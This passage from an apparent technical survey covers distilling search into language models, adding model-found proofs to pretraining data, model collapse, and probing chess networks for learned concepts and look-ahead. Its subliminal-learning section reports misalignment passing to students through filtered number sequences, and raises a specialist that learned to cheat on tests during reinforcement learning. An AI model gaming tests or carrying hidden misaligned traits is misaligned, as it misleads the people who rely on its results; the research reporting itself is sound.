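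Molfetta and colleagues used self-distillation for their board-game searches and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same search records. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning switched on, fine-tuning cut the share of legal moves in unfamiliar games from 100% to 30.6% and the win rate from 53.7% to 16.4%. Self-distillation kept every move legal and raised the win rate to 62.7%. But with reasoning switched off, both methods reached a win rate of 55%, so fine-tuning on the text of the search records probably did the most harm when it replaced a way of reasoning that already worked.

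The method can only teach the student what the teacher copy can do with the information. If the model can't follow a proof, adding the proof to its prompt won't make it a better teacher. A copy that has seen the answer might also favour steps that only make sense if you already know the answer, much as STaR's rationalisation could produce bad reasoning that led to the answer it was given.

### Results or the habit of searching

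R1's students write long chains of thought, as R1 does, so much of what they gained is the habit of searching. Fine-tuning taught the smallest student to work through competition problems but didn't give it R1's knowledge. It scores three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it on GPQA, where a model needs to know a lot of science and random guessing scores 25%.

More search also helps the 7-billion-weight student a great deal. It scores 55.5% on AIME with one attempt and 83.3% when 64 attempts vote, so it is far from reliably producing the answers without search.

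Distillation can shorten the search. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a 35-billion-weight Qwen model, on-policy distillation passed on a teacher's shorter reasoning without reducing the student's performance, even though no reward checked the answers. The student still reasons in writing, and several researchers have tried to remove the writing altogether.

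### Removing the written reasoning

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions using intermediate text. They kept the answers that repeated attempts agreed on, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give those answers immediately. This required no human-labelled answers.

The results depended heavily on the task. When the model had to join the last letters of several words, the best prompting method was to have it rephrase the question before answering, which got 44.5% right. Training raised the accuracy of direct answers from 30% to 98%, well above that figure, presumably because the filter had removed most of the wrong answers. Training did not help on GSM8K's word problems, where the model got about 7% right without reasoning both before and after, compared with more than 50% when it reasoned.

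In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) removed the reasoning gradually. They first trained a model to write out all its working. Then they deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training data, trained until the model had adjusted, and repeated this until only the answer remained. At each stage, the model had to do only slightly more of the calculation internally.

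This let GPT-2 Small, a model with just over 100 million weights, multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. When trained directly on answers, the same model failed beyond four digits. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B reached about 51% without writing any steps, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% when it wrote out its full reasoning.

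The two GSM8K results differ partly because Deng and his co-authors had many more training problems, which helped even the model trained on answers alone. But their gradual method scored 13 points higher than that model, so how the reasoning is removed matters as well as the amount of data. It still scored 17 points below the model that writes out its reasoning.

Success depends on the task, as it does with Duan and colleagues' single-pass training. Multiplication probably suits internalisation because every problem uses the same procedure, which training can fit to the network's layers, while word problems need different steps each time.

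### Small students and borrowed style

A student model can be too small to learn well from its teacher's reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) that models with up to 3 billion weights often learned more from short, simple solutions, or from a mixture of short and long ones, than from long chains of thought alone. To follow a long solution, the student must keep track of thousands of tokens, and one that can't may copy the backtracking and rechecking without the calculations that make them useful.

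The limit isn't absolute, since R1's smallest student scored 28.9% on AIME with 1.5 billion weights. It started from a base model specialised in mathematics and was trained on a very large dataset. Its accuracy on programming problems was only 16.9%, about half GPT-4o's.

Fluent imitation can also hide a lack of skill. Thinking Machines Lab cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) for the finding that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. In that study, human raters thought the imitators' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of specific abilities showed little improvement on tasks the training data didn't cover. Reasoning data filtered for correct answers is better, but a long, confident chain of thought is still poor evidence of a student's ability, so one has to check the student's answers on new problems.

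### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that aren't visible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

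Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to ordinary questions. They filtered its number sequences to exclude those with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 10% of the time, while students of normal teachers almost never did. Students trained on the teacher's reasoning about school mathematics problems also became misaligned.

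The main condition for this transfer is that teacher and student start from the same model or very similar ones. Training a Qwen model on numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano did not give it GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt also had no effect, so the trait is passed on through training and not through a hidden message that any reader could decode.

A short calculation shows why a common origin matters. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and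 the teacher's is

$$\delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \delta) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore can't move in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the input is about. This guarantee wouldn't hold if the student had started from different weights, because its slopes would be different. It also covers only small steps and doesn't establish how much of any particular trait the student picks up, which is why the experiments are needed.

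R1 came from DeepSeek's own base model, while its students were Qwen and Llama models, so this kind of transfer should have been weak. But when developers merge specialists or use self-distillation, they choose teachers with the same origin as the student. If a programming specialist learned to cheat on tests during reinforcement learning, filtering out the answers in which it cheats might not keep the tendency out of the merged model. Cloud and colleagues trained on teacher text rather than on-policy scores, but the calculation above holds for any input, including text that the student wrote.

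## Adding search results to the next model's pretraining data

Developers usually distil reasoning into a model that has already been pretrained, but they can also add one model's discoveries to the text used to pretrain the next. The next model usually starts from new random weights, so traits that pass invisibly between models with a common origin should be less of a concern. Mistakes in its pretraining text matter more than they would in distillation, because developers can build many other models from it.

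### From a solved problem to training text

The route has six steps:

1. Solve. The current model works on a problem until it has a candidate answer.
2. Verify. A proof checker, a set of tests or an expert decides whether the answer is right.
3. Write up. The developer keeps the model's full reasoning, a clean solution without the dead ends, or both.
4. Reword. A model rewrites the result in several forms.
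5. Mix. The developer chooses what share of the training text the results will make up. They can go in from the start or during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on more carefully chosen data.
6. Train. The successor learns to predict all of this text, token by token.

The second step is hardest at the research frontier. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that proofs at this level are hard to verify without expert review. Developers can delete a bad proof from a dataset more easily than they can remove what a finished model has learned from it.

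In the third step, training the next model on a clean solution mostly stores the result in its weights. Including the full reasoning also trains the model to search, but makes the text much longer.

OpenAI has publicly described part of this route. It released ten new results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its account appears in a post by thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them. The account does not cover the fourth step, adding the results to the next model's pretraining data.

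### One wording or many

Rewording a fact in the pretraining data can determine whether a model is able to use it at all. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had also been pretrained on.

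| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The models in the first row had memorised the biographies almost perfectly and could continue them word for word, but they still couldn't correctly answer questions about where a person worked. A larger model, with 682 million weights and 1,350 passes over the biographies, did no better. A much lighter form of fine-tuning barely helped, so the fine-tuning hadn't simply erased the facts.

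A probe that predicted a person's employer from the model's activations showed what had gone wrong. With one biography per person, its predictions just after the person's name were right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, and became accurate only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned that someone with a certain birth date and university works at Meta, instead of linking Meta to the name. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the name had appeared.

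Including questions in pretraining also worked. When Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on everyone's biographies together with questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. But questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in an ordinary pretraining mix. They also found that rewording some people's biographies made it easier to retrieve facts about people who had only one biography, so a developer may not have to reword everything.

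Storage capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

### A new theorem in one document and in many

Suppose a search has proved a theorem about "lantern graphs", an invented type of network: three colours are enough to colour the nodes of any lantern graph so that no two connected nodes match. The manuscript defines lantern graphs on page 1, proves two lemmas, and states the theorem on page 12.

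If this is the only document, a successor that memorises it learns to predict "three" after the lemmas and the opening words of the theorem. It may not be able to answer "How many colours does a lantern graph need?", because the number never came directly after the name in training. It might still find the answer by writing out the manuscript from memory up to page 12. It would then pass the test of answering after written reasoning, but not the test of answering in a single forward pass.

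The developer could instead add many short texts:

- plain statements in different words, some starting with the name and some with the number;
- the same fact in reverse, that a graph needing four colours can't be a lantern graph;
- questions with answers;
- a timetabling problem in which the clashes between exams form a lantern graph, so three time slots are enough;
- summaries of the proof, and the formal statement in Lean.

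By analogy with the biographies, the successor should be able to answer the question directly, and a probe should detect "three" in its activations right after the name. Fifty such texts of 200 tokens each total only 10,000 tokens, perhaps as many as the manuscript.

The analogy has two weak points. First, Allen-Zhu and Li's models saw each biography hundreds of times, whereas a large pretraining run may see a document only once or a few times, so a successor might not even memorise the single manuscript. Second, a theorem is harder to use than an employer's name. A mathematician has to recognise a lantern graph even when the problem doesn't mention the term, and training on rephrasings of the theorem doesn't teach that, however many there are.

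Rewording can also introduce errors. If the theorem holds only for finite graphs and the rewriting model drops "finite", the developer ends up with fifty easily retrieved versions of a false claim. To limit such errors, *RePro* (2025) trains its rewriting model with rewards for faithfulness as well as quality.

### Rewriting ordinary web text

The largest study of rewriting covers general text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared web pages with rewritten web pages and newly generated textbook chapters. A 7-billion-weight model wrote both the rewritten pages and the chapters.

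At larger data budgets, training on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text converged to around 30%.

Part of this gain presumably comes from tidying up bad pages, since the web text was unfiltered. A developer who starts with well-filtered text might gain less.

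The rewriting model doesn't have to be very strong. Text from a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave better results than text from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-weight model gave no further improvement and was sometimes worse. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend small models for rewriting, because rewriting doesn't require prior knowledge of the facts. A small model may be less suitable for rewriting a research proof, which requires identifying the conditions that matter.

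Findings differ somewhat on whether larger successors can train on a higher share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that a mixture with 67% rewritten text fell slightly behind one with 33% as models grew. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that the safe share rises with the logarithm of model size, based on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The two studies used different kinds of text and different measurements, and neither tested models near frontier scale.

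### How much reasoning data, and when

Rewritten web pages contain little search. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested worked solutions instead. They pretrained four models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. One saw only general text. In the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the tokens and came from a small set of long solutions by strong models, a large and varied set of mixed quality, or both. All four then went through fine-tuning on the long solutions. The table shows average scores in percent:

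| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice as much fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small set of long solutions | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The second column uses harder tests, so its scores are comparable only with each other. (Akter and colleagues compare the doubled fine-tuning with a baseline of 26.6, but that figure seems to be an average over several fine-tuning sets. The 29.9 comes from the same set as the rest of the column.)

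Doubling the fine-tuning didn't make up for the missing reasoning data. The gap also remained after reinforcement learning, when the model with both sets averaged 56.7% and the model with neither averaged 37.9%. These results are good evidence that reasoning data in pretraining helps, but weaker evidence that adding it early is better than adding it late, because the baseline never received the same total amount of reasoning data at a later stage.

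Part of the final gap comes from the baseline getting worse. Its average on two exam-question benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, fell from 47.1% after pretraining to 38.9% after all the later training, while the model with both sets rose from 54.5% to 64.9%. The testing method changed between the two measurements, which may explain some of the baseline's drop.

Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters most in pretraining and quality in fine-tuning. The three models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on the long solutions, compared with 31.5% after fine-tuning on the varied set. This suggests using a wide range of solutions early and saving the longest, most careful reasoning for later. But the set of long solutions had only 1.2 million examples. Each example would need about 167,000 tokens to fill 200 billion tokens without repeats, so the pretraining run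 must have repeated them many times. This repetition may have hurt the model pretrained on them as much as the lack of variety did.

Repetition clearly caused trouble in a smaller experiment. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained 150-million-weight models on 10 billion tokens of mathematics and varied the share of worked solutions. They measured the loss on solutions to GSM8K's word problems, where lower is better:

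| Share of worked solutions | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

The worked solutions came to only 277 million tokens, so the last model saw them about 36 times. Its training loss fell to 0.2 while its loss on GSM8K kept rising, the usual sign of memorisation. The best share of worked solutions increased when more distinct ones were available, so 20% is not always best.

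Huang and colleagues then kept solutions at 20% of the total training data and varied when they were introduced. The loss was 1.744 when solutions were included from the beginning, 1.771 when they were introduced 40% of the way through training, and 2.411 at 80%. The researchers recommend starting early. However, in the run with the latest start, the final fifth of training contained only solutions, so the higher loss could be due to the late start, the concentration of solutions, or both.

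Midtraining has practical advantages that these experiments don't measure. A developer can include results that didn't exist when the main run began, and can compare several mixtures without repeating the whole run.

A successor may also need the individual facts that a long proof relies on. Huang and colleagues modelled this with chains of $L$ steps, in which a fraction $q$ of the facts never appears in any chain but all facts appear on their own. For a simplified linear network, the best weight on single facts is approximately

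$$\beta = \frac{1}{2 - z + \sqrt{z^2 - z + 1}}, \qquad z = L(1-q)$$

If half the facts are missing from the chains, the best weight on plain facts is 50% for two-step chains and 58% for four-step chains. Longer chains therefore need more plain facts alongside them, and small transformers showed the same general trend. For the lantern graphs, this suggests stating each lemma separately as well as including the full proof.

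### Model collapse

Training on model output becomes risky when developers repeat it over several generations. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and others showed that models trained on their own output begin to lose information about the true distribution of the data, a problem known as model collapse.

Rare cases are the most exposed. Suppose one solution in 1,000 uses an unusual method, and a developer samples 1,000 solutions to train the next model. The chance that none of them uses the method is

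$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

If the next model trains only on that sample, it has no examples of the method to learn from, and neither do its successors.

Random errors also add up. Suppose each generation estimates a number by averaging $n$ labels from the previous model, with variance $s^2$ around that model's estimate. If every generation throws away the old labels, the variance of the estimate after $t$ generations is $t s^2/n$, which grows without limit. If every generation keeps the old labels, starting with the original human ones, the new labels make up only $1/t$ of the data in generation $t$. The variance is then

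$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{s^2}{n}$$

Keeping the old data reduces the variance after ten generations from 10 times that of the first estimate to 1.55 times. This fits the conclusion in *Context Collapse* that accumulating data can prevent a catastrophe, although synthetic data still causes problems for scaling.

Keeping human data doesn't remove a systematic error. If a share $p$ of the labels comes from a teacher that is always wrong by $b$, the average is off by $pb$, and a squared error of $p^2b^2$ remains no matter how much data the developer collects. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses a case in which a biased teacher labels real inputs. The theory of "strong model collapse" generalises the point, and *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic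 data can stop a model from improving. In the simple example, though, 0.1% leaves a squared error of only a millionth of $b^2$, so the model may stop improving only when the remaining error is too small to notice.

Kang and colleagues' results support this more relaxed reading for rewritten text. The researchers project that mixtures with synthetic text would eventually reach a lower loss than unfiltered web text alone. However, training on synthetic textbooks resembled the predictions of collapse, especially with small amounts of data. The experiments covered only one generation, so they can't show what happens after five.

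Verification reduces the systematic error by removing wrong answers. It can't bring back methods that the model has stopped using, and it may remove more methods if unusual arguments are harder to check. Easy problems can also supply far more of the verified solutions than hard ones, as in ReST-EM.

Average loss can improve while a model gets worse at rare cases. If the loss falls by 0.05 on 99% of tokens and rises by 2 on the other 1%, the average still falls by about 0.03. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text had a slightly narrower range of words than web text, and that words missing from the training data, including some Danish and Turkish ones, had a high loss in testing. Yet web text, which had the widest range, didn't give the best average loss. To detect collapse, a developer therefore has to measure rare cases separately, for instance by counting distinct methods among correct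 solutions or by tracking pass@k at large $k$.

### What developers have disclosed

Several developers say they put model-written reasoning into pretraining. According to Huang and colleagues, Olmo 3's recipe adds reasoning traces during midtraining, and the pretraining data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano includes examples in the style of fine-tuning data. Kang and colleagues cite Meta's description of a midtraining stage for Llama 4 that included synthetic reasoning data. They also cite Phi-4's developers, who found that textbook-style data helps reasoning where more web text adds little, but warned of weaker factual grounding and more hallucination.

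Earlier models can influence a successor by helping to select its training text, even if they write none of it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the FineWeb-Edu dataset. Its makers had a Llama model rate web pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on those ratings to select pages for the dataset.

These disclosures don't show the full loop, in which a developer's reasoning model finds new solutions and its successor learns them in pretraining. The clearest case of a model learning from an earlier version of itself occurs after pretraining. Hugging Face reports that GLM-5's training ends with a distillation pass that uses an earlier checkpoint to restore skills damaged by later reinforcement learning.

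Little is publicly known about the training data of the leading closed models. Akter and colleagues call most frontier pretraining data opaque and midtraining even more proprietary. OpenAI has not published what share of any model's pretraining data came from its reasoning models.

In January 2025, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that much of the point of a model like OpenAI's o1 was to produce training data for its successors. In his view, any problem it solved could become a training example for the next model, once someone removed the dead ends from its reasoning. This is plausible, and the experiments above suggest that the method could work, but his argument is an inference from the economics, not evidence of what OpenAI did.

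### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds, citing Scientific American, that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them. The manuscripts are public, so other developers can collect them.

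The proofs vary in reliability. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI warns that results without one may contain problems. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof and revised fourteen others.

The most famous claims need particular care. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a solution to the free group factor problem and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, none of which mathematicians had confirmed. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) states that the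 consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs.

A formal check also doesn't establish that a result is new. After OpenAI's earlier release of ten results, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A successor trained on such text could learn correct mathematics but a wrong account of where it came from. Poor citation also makes it harder for anyone studying what search adds to a model to distinguish a discovery from a recombination of the existing literature.

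A developer who wanted to train on the collection could start with the formalised results and wait for experts to review the rest. Families with alternative proofs provide some of the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li found important. But related manuscripts can share a mistake, so papers in the same family don't count as independent confirmations. OpenAI also keeps earlier versions public when it makes corrections, so a crawler could collect a faulty proof along with its replacement.

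The remaining 719 manuscripts are tiny by pretraining standards. At a rough guess of 20,000 tokens each, they total about 14 million tokens. The varied reasoning set that Akter and colleagues used has 336 billion, over 20,000 times as many. A single copy of each manuscript would probably have little effect on a large model. Rewording the manuscripts, repeating them or including them in midtraining would increase their effect.

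OpenAI has much more material than it released. It published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families and, according to International Business Times, withheld the prompts. The complete record would include the reasoning behind the other results and the failed attempts on thousands of problems. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026*, which covered the earlier ten results, that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. The figure of 4,000 now gives outsiders a rough idea of how many attempts failed, but only OpenAI can train on them. News reports on the release don't mention whether it has done so, or whether the manuscripts will be used to train a later model.

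## Finding search-derived knowledge inside game-playing networks

A correct lemma in a language model's output may come from reinforcement learning or from something similar in the pretraining data. By contrast, AlphaZero's chess network was trained without human games, so all its chess knowledge came from the rules, its own searches and the results of its own games. With search, it also plays far better than any person, so some of that knowledge may be new to people.

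In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero because it had learned without human games. Researchers had already found human concepts inside other networks, but those networks had learned from human data, which could explain why the concepts were there. AlphaZero's training uses both the search's preferred moves and the final results of games, so finding a concept in its weights doesn't reveal which of these it came from.

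### How a probe works

The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), describes how to read chess concepts from the network's activations with a probe, in four steps:

1. Choose a concept $c$ that a program can compute from the board, such as whether the player to move has both bishops.
2. Run the network on many positions $x$ and record its activations $z_d(x)$ after layer $d$.
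3. Fit a weighted sum of the activations, $g(x) = w^\top z_d(x) + b$, to the concept's values. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Score the probe on positions it has not seen.

For concepts with a numerical value, the third step minimises

$$\sum_x \big(g(x) - c(x)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where the last term pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. The score is $r^2$, the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for. If a mobility score has a variance of 4 and the probe's average squared error is 1, then $r^2$ is 0.75.

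All the information about these concepts is already on the board, so the network can't add any. It can only rearrange the information into a form that is easier to read. This is why the probe has to be simple: a large enough classifier could work out mobility from the board by itself. McGrath and colleagues used four controls:

- A probe on the raw board shows how much a weighted sum can read before the network has done anything.
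- A probe on an untrained network shows how much comes from spreading the board over thousands of random combinations.
- A probe trained on random labels shows whether the method finds patterns where there are none. Its score was zero everywhere.
- Testing on 30,000 held-out positions shows whether the probe merely memorised the 100,000 it trained on.

Even a probe that passes all four can't show that the network uses the information, so researchers also change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations from another position (activation patching). Damaging a network almost anywhere can make it play worse, so these tests also need a control, which is to check that the same damage in a different place does less harm.

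### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed each of the network's 20 main layers at many points during a million training steps. They looked for 116 concepts of their own and for parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation formula, such as mobility and king safety.

Many concepts were hard to detect with probes at any layer until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training, after which probe accuracy improved quickly. Accuracy typically rose through the early layers and levelled off after layer 10, so the network computes these concepts in its first half.

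There were exceptions. For example, it kept getting easier in later layers to read whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Recognising such a threat requires looking one move ahead, so the later layers may be doing part of that calculation.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the network's value output from a handful of human concepts. Together with the probes and the network's opening moves, this gives a rough timeline:

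| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict the value output |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network quickly adopts popular opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts become readable |
| 128,000 | The value output implies roughly the piece values that beginners learn |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, compared games between versions of the network from different stages of training before he saw the other results. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000. He attributed this to the earlier version's crude evaluation of material, which fits the timeline.

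The team ran no interventions, so these results are correlations. One concept, Stockfish's score for material imbalance, looks like information the network computes but doesn't use directly. Probes could read it in early layers but not in the last main layer, and it got almost no weight in predicting the value output.

A falling probe score doesn't necessarily mean the network has lost knowledge. Probes predicted Stockfish's threat score less accurately as AlphaZero got stronger, and they predicted Stockfish's material score less accurately in the later layers after 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero may have developed a better way to judge threats than the human-written formula, in which case the probe would be measuring how far AlphaZero's judgment differs from that formula.

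The network's knowledge beyond human concepts probably lies in the part of its activations that these probes couldn't explain. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without labels, and most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. All the probe positions came from human games, which may rarely contain the situations where AlphaZero's ideas differ most from human ones.

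A confident preference in one network may also be an accident of training, which can easily be mistaken for an insight into chess. The team trained AlphaZero four times and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening where experts now consider two replies about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply probabilities of 89% and 93%, while the other two gave it 6% and 8% and strongly preferred the alternative.

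### Reading the next move but one

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) combined probes with interventions to test whether Leela's network looks ahead to future moves in a single forward pass. They studied a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, which keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

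In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network chooses the sacrifice by looking ahead to the checkmate, its activations for h4 should strongly affect that choice, even though the rook doesn't move there until the third move.

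They tested this with activation patching. For every puzzle, they made a copy of the position with one small change, such as a missing piece, that ruined the solution. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square with those from the copy. They measured the effect as the drop in the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct first move.

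In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the first move's target. Patching the most sensitive of these reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%. General damage from patching is unlikely to explain the gap, because the comparison used the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle.

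The network, a transformer, passes information between squares through attention heads, which assign a weight to every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting the weight for that pair to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

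Other heads follow the squares that a particular piece, such as a knight, can reach. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece will do once it reaches that square.

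Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square, given the first. It was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

The puzzles were not a representative sample. The researchers started with 900,000 and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller network didn't. They removed the puzzles Leela failed because they had no reason to expect a network that missed the right continuation to represent it internally. The 92% therefore applies only to difficult positions that the network gets right. Sacrifices are also overrepresented. The opponent's reply lands on the first move's target square in 83% of these puzzles, against 47% in the original set, and the effects are weaker when the reply lands elsewhere.

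The selection prevents us from telling how often the network looks ahead, but doesn't undermine the finding that it sometimes does. Sandmann and colleagues' lost solutions provide some of the missing evidence, since look-ahead worked normally in those cases even though the final output was wrong.

The result also changes what we should expect compilation to preserve, because training on search results alone stored a small part of the search procedure in the weights. This version of Leela learned from searches that an earlier model had run. Such training targets record the search's preferences but not the replies that led to them, so the network has to reconstruct some of those replies to predict the search's choice, and it evidently learned to do so.

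### Seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found signs of the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz also counts each player's turn separately, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. At the seventh move, the probe's accuracy was low, though still above that of a probe on a random network.

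The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head mattered much. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles with two such captures in a row, but almost none when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. Some heads also behaved differently when checkmate was near.

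A tool for reading the network's plans would have the same problem. If its designer tested it only on sacrifices, it could work very well on them but miss most of what the network does in quieter positions.

Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz examined this with 609 puzzles with alternative solutions. Disrupting the squares involved in one solution often made the network switch to the other, so it appears to consider more than one continuation. This is closer to search than following a single line, but it doesn't establish that the network compares the two as MCTS does.

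Cruz's probes could read the squares of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth), but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they were distinct from the squares of the player's own moves. The two results may differ because the network uses the information indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time would miss.

### Getting concepts from the search tree

The probes described so far all look for something the researcher can already specify. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for ideas nobody had specified, by comparing the lines AlphaZero's search chose with the ones it rejected.

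They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. The difference between the versions is something the network learned late in training, so these positions are more likely to involve advanced ideas. For each one, the search supplied its preferred line of play and several worse ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_{t,j}^-$ the activations in a worse line that branches off at move $j$. A concept is the sparsest vector $v$ that scores the preferred line higher throughout:

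$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_{t,j}^- \;\text{ for all } t \text{ and } j$$

A vector of zeros satisfies these inequalities as written, so a working version needs a minimum margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequalities. It skips pairs of lines that the search rated about equal.

A small example shows what the inequalities do. Suppose that a network has only three neurons and that we compare two lines at two points:

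| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, first point | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Worse line, first point | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Preferred line, second point | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Worse line, second point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

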